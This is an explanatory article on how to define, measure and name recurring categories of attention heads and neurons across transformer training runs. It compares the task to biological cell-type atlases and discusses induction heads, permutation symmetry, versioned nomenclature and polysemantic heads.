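# How to build and validate a taxonomy of attention heads and neurons across neural networks

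## What attention heads, neurons and cell types are

A taxonomy of neural network components sorts the parts of trained networks by what they do, much as biologists sort brain cells. The networks here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Their components include attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and feed-forward neurons, which process information one word at a time. A component is a unit that the network's architecture fixes before training starts, but what it does is learned during training rather than chosen in advance.

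In recent years, researchers have named components that seem to recur across neural networks. They have mostly named them one at a time, often after studying a single network closely. Biologists were in a similar position with cells for more than a century, and they have begun to address it with large, systematic surveys called cell-type atlases.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". This input has nine tokens, counting the full stop, and a good model will give "sat" a high probability as the tenth.

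The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The layers alternate between attention and feed-forward, starting with attention. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at position nine into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

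An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. Code usually stacks their results and multiplies the whole stack by one large matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same as each head adding its own contribution to the stream, so anyone classifying heads can measure each one's output separately.

Take a head's work at the final "cat", position nine. The head computes a score for each position from one to nine and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The table of all such weights, with a row for every token, is the head's attention pattern. The head then takes a transformed copy of the vector at each position, mixes the copies in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream at position nine. Write x_j for the vector at position j, and A_ij for the weight that position i gives to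 position j. Leaving out a scaling constant:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Training sets the four W matrices. W_Q and W_K act here only through their product, the QK circuit (for query and key), which determines where the head attends. W_O and W_V also act here only through their product, the OV circuit (for output and value), which determines what the head copies from there. Two heads can therefore attend to similar places but copy completely different things.

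Feed-forward layers never mix positions. Each one consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. In the standard design, neuron k multiplies the vector x by its own input weights w_k, adds a constant b_k, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function φ. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its output weights u_k to the stream, scaled by that number:

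output at x = Σ_k φ(w_k · x + b_k) u_k

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out of the models they analyzed, and reported limited success in finding individual neurons they could interpret.

### Components with names

A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. In the example, it attends from "sat" to "cat" and adds a record to the stream at "sat" that the preceding token was "cat". By itself, this record is of little use for prediction, but a later layer uses it.

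An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. At the second "cat", its QK circuit gives a high score to any position whose preceding token was "cat". Here that is the position of the earlier "sat", where the previous-token head stored a record of the preceding token. The OV circuit then copies "sat" forward, which raises its probability as the next token. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated several times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The mechanism needs one head to use the output of another in an earlier layer, so networks with a single attention layer don't have it.

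Neurons are usually named after the tokens that activate them. If a neuron's input weights lined up with the vector for a full stop, its activation in the example would be high at position seven and near zero at the other eight, and "full-stop neuron" would be a fair name. Many real components are harder to name, either because they do several unrelated jobs (they are polysemantic) or because the network spreads one job over many of them (superposition).

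The induction head was named before it was clearly defined. Elhage and colleagues studied one two-layer network without feed-forward layers. They measured how strongly each second-layer head drew on each first-layer head, and found that several depended on a single first-layer head. That head attended mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two back, so even the first example of a previous-token head was not a pure one. They called the heads that depended on it induction heads. Less than three months later, Olsson and colleagues, who included several of the same people, admitted that they had been "a bit vague" about the definition. They had noticed some behaviours and mechanisms that tended to go together, and had named the heads that showed them.

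Olsson and colleagues replaced this with a behavioural test. An induction head is now any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, raises the probability of whatever token came next the last time. They tested 34 transformers and found that heads score along a continuum, with a clear subset far above chance. Named components are rarely studied this thoroughly. More often, the name is based on one behaviour in one model, and using it for other models presumes that the same features and circuits occur there. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer networks.

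### Why "layer 5, head 3" means nothing in the next network

Researchers refer to a component by its address, such as layer 5, head 3. Inside one network the address is exact. It fails as soon as there is a second training run, meaning another network trained from its own random starting weights, even if the architecture and the training text are the same. (Runs that differ only in the random seed are replicates.)

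An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Li and Shen (2026) explain in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that swapping all four matrices of head 3 with those of head 7 therefore leaves the layer's output exactly the same for every input. The same holds for reordering neurons in a feed-forward layer, if each neuron's input weights, constant and output weights move together. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer with twelve heads has 479,001,600 possible orderings, and all of them compute the same function.

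Training is equally likely to produce any of these orderings. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves this for networks whose starting weights, within each layer, are independent draws from one distribution. If the heads or neurons in a layer are shuffled before training, along with their starting weights, training produces the same final network with the same shuffle applied. Every ordering is equally likely at the start, so every ordering of the result is too. The "head 3" part of an address is therefore random.

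The "layer 5" part is slightly more informative, because heads in different layers are not interchangeable. An induction head, for example, has to come after the previous-token head that feeds it. But this only constrains the order of the heads, and nothing in the symmetry argument ties a function to the fifth layer rather than the sixth.

Besides reordering, a network's weights can be changed in other ways without affecting what it computes. Li and Shen show that one can multiply a head's W_Q by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in W_K without changing any attention score. The same is true of W_V and W_O in the OV circuit. Some ways of encoding word position, such as the widely used rotary scheme, restrict these changes. Two heads can therefore behave identically even though their individual matrices look completely different, so a comparison has to use the products of the paired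 matrices. The residual stream has no preferred axes either, since one can rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing what the network computes.

To measure the effect of a single training example, Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, from eight seeds. They describe two runs with different seeds as computing nearly the same function "in an essentially rotated basis". Each seed set both the starting weights and the order of the training text, so their effects can't be separated in this result. Symmetry explains why a component's counterpart in another run would have a different address. But because the two functions are only nearly the same, symmetry doesn't guarantee that a counterpart exists, and this has to be measured.

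### What a cell-type atlas is

Biologists have sorted cells into types for more than 150 years, using shape, location, function and, later, molecules. In *The Human Cell Atlas*, a plan to catalogue every cell type in the human body, Regev, Teichmann and colleagues (2017) criticised these classifications for using different criteria that nobody had fully related to one another. They added that the molecular classifications relied largely on markers that researchers had found by accident or picked for convenience. Classifications of attention heads have much the same problems, with behaviours in place of markers.

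An atlas replaces this with one procedure for all cells. Researchers measure a very large number of cells in the same way, usually by recording which genes are active in each. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* describes the usual next steps, which are to select the genes that vary most, compress the data to fewer dimensions and run a clustering algorithm. Each resulting cluster is only a candidate cell type. Many clusters match a type that biologists already knew, or subdivide one. When clusters do neither, some researchers merge or split them until they fit the older types, while others keep the clusters that the gene data produced.

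The groups then go into a hierarchy. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, measured about 7 million cells from mouse brains and kept the 4 million or so that passed quality control. Their hierarchy has four nested levels:

| Level | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Class | 34 |
| Subclass | 338 |
| Supertype | 1,201 |
| Cluster | 5,322 |

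A group at any of these levels is called a category, and a type is the finest category that the evidence supports. Finding that level takes empirical testing. When Yao and colleagues held back some of the cells and had a classifier reassign them, the median accuracy was 0.98 for subclasses but 0.87 for clusters. They also checked where each group is located, using a second dataset of about 4.3 million cells measured in place in brain slices, and found that groups defined by gene activity alone mostly occupy specific regions.

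Callaway, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex*, took such checks further by recording the electrical responses and gene activity of more than 1,300 mouse neurons, and the shape of about half of them. A neuron's subclass largely predicted its shape and electrical behaviour. At the finest level, few types were uniform in these properties, and neighbouring types often shaded into one another. They found 116 types in mouse, 127 in human and 94 in marmoset when they classified each species separately, but only 45 in the classification shared by all three. The drop may partly reflect real differences between species, and some of it may come from clustering too finely or too coarsely, or from the difficulty of aligning very similar types. They could not determine how much each factor contributed.

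The newest atlas includes this comparison in its design. It covers the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, in humans, macaques and marmosets. *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia* clustered the cells of each species separately, using four to nine donors per species, before organizing the clusters into a common hierarchy. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026) reported in November that this produced 61 consensus groups from 1.8 million cell nuclei.

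Replicates of a network are like animals of one species, and models of other sizes or architectures are like other species. Measurement is harder to translate, because an attention head has no genes, and no single measurement of a head is as authoritative as gene activity is for a cell.

### What a taxonomy would be good for

Suppose a safety team finds a few heads whose activity gives warning of some unwanted behaviour, and builds a monitor that reads them. When the company trains its next model, the monitor's list of addresses is useless, and the team has to search again. If the heads belonged to a category with measurable criteria, the team could measure the new model's heads, find the members and reattach the monitor. Other findings about what a head does could be carried over to new models in the same way. This benefit is mostly prospective for transformers but already routine in biology,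 where Yao and colleagues offer an online tool, MapMyCells, that places a researcher's new cells in the existing mouse taxonomy. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* gives similar reasons for a shared classification across species, namely common names and genetic tools that can target a chosen cell type.

The other benefit is knowing what share of the whole each kind makes up. Callaway and colleagues compare their work to a population census, which records both the kinds and their proportions. Lists of named heads don't give proportions. The GPT-2 model that Speck and Shepard trained has 144 heads and 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and someone who has explained ten of the heads can't tell whether the other 134 are variants of the ten, do something else, or do very little. Elhage and colleagues did make one such count for a whole network and found that 10 of its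 12 heads mainly copied tokens, but it was a toy network with a single attention layer and no feed-forward neurons.

To build a taxonomy, researchers first decide what it means for a component to belong to a category, how to record that, and whether a whole head or a single neuron is the right unit to classify. They then measure the components, cluster them, and look for each one's counterparts in other training runs. With several networks, they can test the categories, redefine those that fail, and try the rest on models of other sizes and architectures. Interventions provide a separate check. For example, researchers can ablate a component, which removes its contribution, to see what changes. Some components will not meet any category's criteria. These stay labeled "unassigned", and the results should include how many there are.

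## Deciding what a category means and how to record it

A taxonomy needs a rule for deciding which components belong to each category. Researchers can group components that score above a threshold on one diagnostic, that cluster together across many measurements, that work by the same mechanism, or that play the same causal role in the model's behaviour. These rules tend to agree on the clearest examples and disagree on the rest, so the choice of rule affects which components share a name and how many each category contains.

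### What each kind of definition gets right and wrong

Current studies often use thresholds to label heads. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), a study of induction circuits, uses the usual test on repeated random tokens. It measures how strongly a head attends from each token in the repeat to the token that followed its first occurrence. For previous-token heads, it measures attention to the preceding position. A head gets the name if its average score exceeds a cutoff of 0.3 or 0.5. The test takes little compute, and anyone can repeat it on another model.

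The cutoff is the weak point. Scores form a continuum, so heads at 0.29 and 0.31 may be practically the same even if the cutoff separates them. Some researchers instead use a percentile, such as the top 5% of heads, but this labels some heads as induction heads even in a network that has none.

Clustering doesn't need a separate cutoff for each category, and it can find groups that nobody thought to test for. But the result depends on which measurements the researcher uses and how they set up the algorithm. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* lists algorithm settings among the reasons why studies of cells find different clusters. Clustering also doesn't show what the members of a cluster do.

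A definition by mechanism describes how a head or neuron produces its behavior. In *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions (often confuse AI alignment discussions)*, Chan argues that knowing the correct mechanism lets researchers predict much more, such as how a head will respond to slightly different text. But the proposed mechanism may be wrong. In Chan's example, people once explained fire as the escape of a substance called phlogiston. That explanation was false, but they could still identify fires by a behavioral definition, "hot, orange and useful for cooking".

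Causal role, meaning what would change if the component were removed, is closest to what a safety team cares about. It also depends most on the rest of the network, because removing a head may change little if other heads do the same job. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on natural text, either alone or mixed with snippets in which 20 random tokens occurred twice. The snippets raised the heads' induction scores. But ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer caused the largest relative drop in in-context learning (the use of earlier text to improve later predictions) in the models trained on natural text alone. The snippets had apparently spread the function across more heads, so a higher score did not mean that the model depended more on the head.

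### Induction heads by pattern and by mechanism

In a small enough network, defining a category by attention pattern or by mechanism can select the same heads. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a small model with nine heads per layer on a task that requires finding a match and copying what came after it. Around training step 200, the error fell sharply as heads in the first layer became previous-token heads and heads in the next layer became induction heads. The heads with the induction pattern were also the ones that used the two-head mechanism.

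Heads are harder to categorise in GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced the heads involved in such sentences. Two induction heads (layer 5, head 5 and layer 6, head 9) help register that "John" has occurred twice. Their output passes through other heads to two "name mover" heads (layer 9, heads 6 and 9), which copy the answer to the end of the sentence. Variengien points out in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that all four are in the top 10% of the model's heads for both the induction attention pattern and copying. The behavioural test therefore puts them in one category, although the two pairs do different jobs and the name movers depend on the induction heads.

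Variengien suspects the test itself causes some of this. Random tokens remove everything a head might respond to in real text, so induction is one of the few useful things left for it to do. The test can also miss heads. Variengien and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but score low on the test.

A head that performs induction may not use the mechanism from the two-layer network. It could match the last two tokens instead of one. In a model that encodes position, an earlier head could find where the current token last occurred and pass on that position, and the later head could attend to the next position. The attention pattern would be the same, but the circuit would have no previous-token head. A strict mechanistic definition would exclude such a head, but a behavioural one would include it.

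Papers also disagree about what the behavioural test should contain. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to be in the top 5% for both attention pattern and copying. About 51 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pass each test, but only seven pass both. That is more than the two or three expected if the scores were unrelated, but it excludes most of the heads with the right attention pattern. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the attention pattern is enough. It relies on earlier experiments that pruned heads starting with the weakest copiers, in which the model's ability to copy declined almost linearly from the first heads removed. If nearly all heads copy a little, copying doesn't distinguish induction heads well. That is a fair reason to give the copying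 score less weight, but dropping the copying test and keeping the 5% cutoff would make the category in Llama about seven times larger.

So the term "induction head" is ambiguous without a stated test. The practical solution is to define membership by behaviour, which researchers can measure in any model, and to record mechanism and causal role as separate evidence.

### How biologists argued the same point

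Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether shape, connections, electrical behaviour, molecular markers or developmental origin should define a type of neuron. At the 2005 Petilla Convention they agreed on standard terms for describing the inhibitory neurons of the cortex, but not on a classification. In *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types*, Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues (2020) attribute the lack of agreement partly to small samples. Many early studies described dozens or at most hundreds of neurons, out of nearly 20 billion in the human neocortex. Experts mostly agreed on what a chandelier cell was but were much less clear about basket cells, a major group.

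Yuste and colleagues proposed defining a cell type operationally, as a statistical group in gene-activity data for which no single marker is necessary or sufficient. The definition is probabilistic, as in "soft" clustering, which gives a cell a probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning it to exactly one ("hard" clustering). They expected some types to have sharp boundaries and others to overlap. The definition is also hierarchical, so lumpers, who prefer broad types, and splitters, who prefer narrow ones, can use different levels of the same tree. They wanted clusters to stay the same under different statistical methods and to agree with independent kinds of data.

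Most of this also applies to heads, but the probabilities can be ambiguous. If a head has a probability of 0.5 for each of two categories, we might be unable to tell from the measurements which one it belongs to, or it might be polysemantic and belong to both. Chan cites a head in a four-layer model that acts as both an induction head and an imprecise previous-token head. A taxonomy should therefore give each head a separate score for every category, without forcing the scores to add up to one.

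Doyle (2022), in *Cell types as species*, cites a count of 34 species concepts and describes one reason why biologists can't settle on a single one. As two populations diverge, they acquire differences in no fixed order. They may look different before they stop interbreeding, or the other way round. Everyone agrees that there is one species at the start and two at the end, but in the "gray zone" between, the count depends on the criterion. Doyle suggests that disputes about cell types may have the same source. GPT-2's name movers raise a similar problem because they meet the behavioural criteria for induction heads but have a different role.

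Doyle also discusses the idea that species and cell types are "homeostatic property clusters". Members of such a cluster share most of a set of properties, though no single property is required, and an underlying mechanism keeps the properties together. Induction heads got their name in much this way. But under this idea, a category also needs an explanation of why its properties go together, which clustering alone doesn't provide.

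A new taxonomy must also deal with the names people already use. The Cell Ontology, a shared dictionary of cell types, had 3,228 terms in its December 2025 release. Its editors use a classical type when a cluster of cells matches it cleanly and several kinds of evidence support the match. They give priority to the clusters where classical work was incomplete, especially in the brain. For example, one group of human cortical neurons expresses the gene LAMP5 but forms a cluster separate from the main LAMP5 group. A definition based on the gene would merge the two groups, but the editors follow the clusters and keep them separate. Before accepting a type defined this way, they require either an atlas that combines several sources or support from several independent atlases. They also require agreement on the reference data and look for evidence beyond gene activity where possible.

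Attention heads need both policies. Induction heads and previous-token heads are well established, so a clustering that scattered either type across several clusters would be suspect. Most other heads have no classical type to preserve, and adjusting clusters to fit a name based on one model would only spread the error.

### Levels of category

Yao and colleagues built their mouse atlas from the bottom up, starting by comparing gene activity between every pair of clusters. Genes for transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off, separated distant clusters best. The team used these genes to group the clusters into supertypes, subclasses and classes, then corrected a small fraction of the assignments after closer study. They also defined seven broad "neighbourhoods" for analysis, but left them out of the hierarchy because their memberships overlap.

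Here is a hypothetical branch of a similar hierarchy for heads:

| Level | Category | What separates it from its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Content-matching heads | Attention depends on which tokens occur, and not on a fixed distance |
| Subclass | Induction heads | Attention goes to what followed an earlier match |
| Supertype | Token-copying induction heads | Attention goes to the next token, and not to the end of the next word |
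| Type | Latest-match induction heads | Given several earlier matches, attention goes to the most recent |

There is some evidence for the two lowest levels. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that some heads attend to the next token to copy and others to the end of the word being copied. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which it reads as the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", the first kind attends to "window" and the second to "ane". Saanum (2025) found that when a token has occurred several times before, some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B attend more to what followed the latest occurrence and others to what followed the first. Some also take account of the token before the repeated one. The standard test can't reveal either difference, because random tokens don't form words and, in a sequence that repeats once, nearly every token has only one earlier match.

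Categories at the same level should also overlap as little as possible. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) scored heads for three steps in following an abstract rule: turning tokens into variables, continuing the pattern of variables, and turning the result back into a token. The scores were largely unrelated, so mostly different heads scored high on each step.

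A property that is typical of a category may not hold for everything below it. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* warns that a marker for a broad group may be absent in some of its rarer subtypes. The Cell Ontology once stated that taste receptor cells are part of the tongue, but arthropods can taste and have no tongues. Similarly, "attends to the next token" would be a poor property to record for all induction heads if a subclass includes heads that attend to the ends of words. Recording layer numbers is equally risky if they come from a single model.

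### Grouping heads by presumed role

The best-known overall scheme for heads takes a different approach. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, surveyed the heads that other researchers had named, and sorted them into four stages adapted from accounts of human thought:

| Stage | Examples of heads |
|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling | Memory heads, which retrieve facts learned in training |
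| In-context identification | Previous-token, duplicate-token and name mover heads |
| Latent reasoning | Induction heads; successor heads, which go from one item in an ordered series to the next |
| Expression preparation | Amplification heads, which strengthen the chosen answer |

The scheme is a helpful index to a scattered literature, and it suggests roles to look for. It has a basic problem as a taxonomy because its stages came from theories about people rather than measurements of heads. Zheng and colleagues describe how researchers found each kind of head, but there is no common test for assigning a new head to a stage.

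Zheng and colleagues' own example shows the difficulty. For the "John and Mary" task, they put the name movers in the second stage and have induction heads join later, as the model moves between the second and third stages. But in the GPT-2 small circuit that Variengien describes, information flows from the induction heads to the name movers. Zheng and colleagues do allow the stages to loop and skip, but this makes their scheme hard to refute. Their example also ends with an amplification head, a kind that researchers had described in work on multiple-choice questions.

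The survey also can't be used to judge how common each kind of head is. Most of the named heads fall in the two middle stages, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to researchers' interest in how models use context. It would be better to record a category's presumed role as a label, as Yao and colleagues did with neighbourhoods, and let that label overlap with the hierarchy.

### Why types should recur at all

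The comparison with cells does not extend to origins. Apart from small mutations, all the cells in an animal have the same genome, and an inherited developmental programme determines which genes each cell uses. A mouse and a human usually share a cell type because they inherited it from a common ancestor.

Separate training runs have no common ancestor. They share training data, an architecture and an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), but nothing in the random starting weights specifies an induction head. If induction heads appear in two runs, the explanation is convergence, as with the wings of birds and bats. The Cell Ontology's editors treat convergence as a possible confounder when they match cells between distant species, but for separately trained networks it is the normal case. Doyle notes that if similarity alone defined a species, identical organisms from another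 planet would belong to it. Most systematists reject that view, but a taxonomy of heads has to group them by similarity alone because they have no shared descent.

Types should therefore recur only where shared conditions push different runs towards the same solution. Architecture is one such condition, since a network with one attention layer can't form the two-head circuit. Data is another, because training on repetitive text rewards copying, but it isn't always enough. Sabry and Belz also trained models on snippets that repeated 20 tokens in reverse order, and scores for backward-copying heads stayed near zero at every model size. A plausible reason is that each position receives information only from earlier ones. Induction uses a token's record of what came before it, and the mirrored mechanism would need a record of what came after, which a token can't carry.

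Types should recur most reliably when their job greatly improves prediction and the architecture can do it in only a few ways. Where many solutions work equally well, two training runs may divide the work differently and have no types in common at that level. A hierarchy is also less natural for heads than for cells. Yuste and colleagues justify a tree of cell types partly on the grounds that development and evolution branch. Heads have no such history, and hierarchical clustering produces a tree whether or not the data are hierarchical.

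Fine-tuned models are an exception because they descend from another network. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Of the ten heads that most strongly carried a user's stated opinion, seven were at the same addresses in both versions, as were nine of the ten heads for retrieving the answer. Anyone counting how often a type recurs should treat such a pair as one training run.

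### A record for each category

*Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain* (Miller, Gouwens and colleagues, 2020) presents a record that tracks a group of cells even when its name changes. Every taxonomy gets an identifier containing its date, and every group gets a number within its taxonomy. A group can have one preferred name, which is what the researchers call it, one aligned name, which links it to the matching group in other taxonomies, and any number of synonyms. The record also includes who assigned each name and where the group first appeared.

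For example, a rare type of inhibitory neuron has the preferred name "Inh L1-6 SST NPY" in one human dataset and "Sst Chodl" in mouse, with "Sst Chodl" as the aligned name in both. A human dataset based on chemical marks on DNA could not separate these cells from several related types. Its record for the combined group has no aligned name and lists the types in the group.

A record for induction heads could look like this (the identifier, level and membership rule are only illustrations):

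| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AH20261205_14 (category 14 in the taxonomy of 5 December 2026) |
| Preferred name | Induction head |
| Synonyms | Behavioural induction head |
| Level | Subclass, within content-matching heads |
| Diagnostic test | 30 sequences of 50 random tokens, each shown twice. Attention score: average attention from a repeated token to the one that followed it before. Copying score: how far the head's output favours the correct next token over 512 tokens absent from the sequence |
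| Membership rule | Attention score above 0.3, and copying score above the null baseline (the score of a head with no tendency to copy) |
| Models examined | 34 transformers (Olsson and colleagues); GPT-2 small (Variengien); Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*). Cutoffs differ between studies |
| Evidence | Behaviour: present in small and large models. Mechanism: known for small networks. Causal role: ablation harms in-context learning in models of up to 1 billion parameters (Sabry and Belz) |
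| Known problems | Two name movers in GPT-2 small score highly. The test can't detect heads that copy whole words |
| Version | 1.0, with date, person responsible and list of changes |

The diagnostic test comes from *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, and the attention cutoff is the lower of the two cutoffs in *What Survives the Reset*. The record should come with the raw scores of all heads so that others can apply a different cutoff without repeating the measurements.

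A taxonomy needs rules for naming categories when they change. Miller and colleagues tie each identifier to one version of a taxonomy, so an old identifier always refers to the same group. If a category splits, the old name should stay with the broader group and the parts should get new names. For example, if "induction head" were split into token-copying and word-copying heads, earlier findings would stay attached to the broader group until someone tested them on each part. If two categories merge, the merged category needs a new identifier, and both old names become synonyms. Changing the diagnostic test also requires a new version, even if the name stays the same, because the category's membership may change.

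A name can also become misleading without any split or merger. Brain atlases now contain "L4" neurons, named after layer 4 of the cortex, in regions that have no layer 4. The Cell Ontology's editors have tried adding "-like" to such names, but this produces terms that nobody uses. Editors can instead keep the familiar name and state the exception in the record. "Name mover" could become misleading in the same way if the heads turn out to move other words as well. A name based on measured behaviour is less likely to go out of date than one based on a single task.

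Each new version should come with a table that translates the old categories into the new ones. The Allen Institute, which has produced many of the brain atlases, is often asked how cell types in its early studies correspond to those in later ones. *Annotation Comparison Explorer (ACE)* describes a tool that now provides such tables. Versioned taxonomies are still awkward for databases that combine many sources, which is why the cell types in *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* are also being added to the Cell Ontology. Research on attention heads would likewise need both taxonomies that change with the data and a more stable dictionary of names.

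## Choosing the unit to classify

The record for induction heads describes each head as a single unit with one set of scores. Biologists can usually describe a cell this way, because a membrane separates it from its neighbours. A network's architecture separates heads and neurons just as clearly, but training can give one head several jobs or spread one job across several heads. Researchers could therefore classify whole components, parts of heads, or features, which are patterns in the network's activity found using a second model trained for that purpose.

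### What three heads do in ordinary text

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied what attention heads in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 do across a broad sample of text, not only in the narrow tasks that gave many heads their names. They used an interactive tool for inspecting heads, also called HeadVis.

Earlier work had studied one early-layer head for its part in tracking line width. From each line break, this head attends to a previous line break. It also does two unrelated things in ordinary text. Haiku splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It does much the same with long words split into several tokens, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

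The three behaviours might still be one if the head turned the different tokens into similar vectors. To check, the team collected three vectors for each of the token pairs that gave the head's largest outputs: the query (W_Q times the vector at the attending position), the key (W_K times the vector at the attended position) and the output. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each of the queries, keys and outputs, and together they covered most of the examples.

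Luger and colleagues use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not as proof, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect attention. A stronger test, which they leave to future work, would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and together reproduce the original. They also tried different years in a fixed sentence and found that even the simplest behaviour has an unexpected limit, as the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986.

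Another head was known for answering multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. PCA showed one continuous cloud with no clusters. In the examples the team analysed, the OV circuit always copied what was stored at the attended position. The QK circuit matched two kinds of position, one where the model was about to mention something and one whose content the model had marked as relevant. This happened in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment-classification function and a dialogue between two speakers.

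The features involved were different each time, so the head could have had many similar jobs. To check, the team passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, which the key weights had brought close to it even though they were almost unrelated to it in the residual stream. When the team repeated this with a year feature in the line-width head, the nearby features were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, but they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test. If they are right, the head needs one broader name.

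The researchers only partly understood a third head, in a middle layer, which attends mostly between places, people and sports teams. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team Kidd is best known for. This suggested that the head picks out whatever doesn't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other.

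The head's vectors fit this account. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and 0.01 between a country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, the similarity between countries and their own cities is positive (0.17), so the head's weights reverse its sign.

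In ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some examples had no places, and others had only places from one region. In one text, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the "a" in "a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia to that "a". When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. So the head was still responding to a mismatch, but nobody could have seen this from the tokens. Someone classifying the head from the 185 sentences would have labeled it confidently, even though Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what it does with places.

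Heads with several jobs may be very common. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, which suggests that about 90% do at least two jobs. The team also checked one head without using features. Layer 10, head 2 appeared to both copy digits and complete web addresses, and ablating it harmed each task more than ablating any other head in that layer. But the 90% figure is probably too high, because the answer-selection head's features would also have looked unrelated. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed patterns at some levels of abstraction.

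### Why extra jobs are a bigger problem for neurons

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) mentions earlier reports of neurons that respond to both academic citations and Korean text. A neuron can only scale its output weights u_k up or down, so later layers can't distinguish the two from that neuron's output alone. They can do so only by also using other neurons that respond differently to citations and Korean, so the information is in superposition across several neurons.

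Luger and colleagues point out that a head is less restricted than a neuron. Its output depends on W_O W_V x_j, which can vary in as many independent directions as the head has dimensions (128 in Llama-3.1-8B). It can write information about years in one direction and about split words in another, and later layers can read each without help from other heads. A head can therefore be polysemantic with or without superposition, whereas a polysemantic neuron always involves superposition. The team did not determine whether the line-width head's polysemanticity involves superposition.

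The difference matters when a taxonomy gives each component only one label. If a head does three complete jobs by itself, a single label leaves out two of them, and the taxonomy undercounts their categories. Ablation doesn't reveal the omission, because it disrupts all three jobs at once. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) puts it, ablation shows that the head is important but not what function it serves. Allowing several labels per component prevents the undercount.

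With superposition, extra labels may not help. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) gives a theoretical example in which a network compresses three tasks into two heads. A taxonomy of heads would contain two units that are hard to describe and could miss all three tasks.

It is not yet clear how often a single function is spread across several heads in real language models. In *Progress on Attention*, which they describe as preliminary, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained models to imitate one attention layer using many features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the models needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and the features were harder to interpret. A study by He and colleagues replaced each attention layer with thousands of smaller units and found that about 25% of the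 units corresponded to more than one original head.

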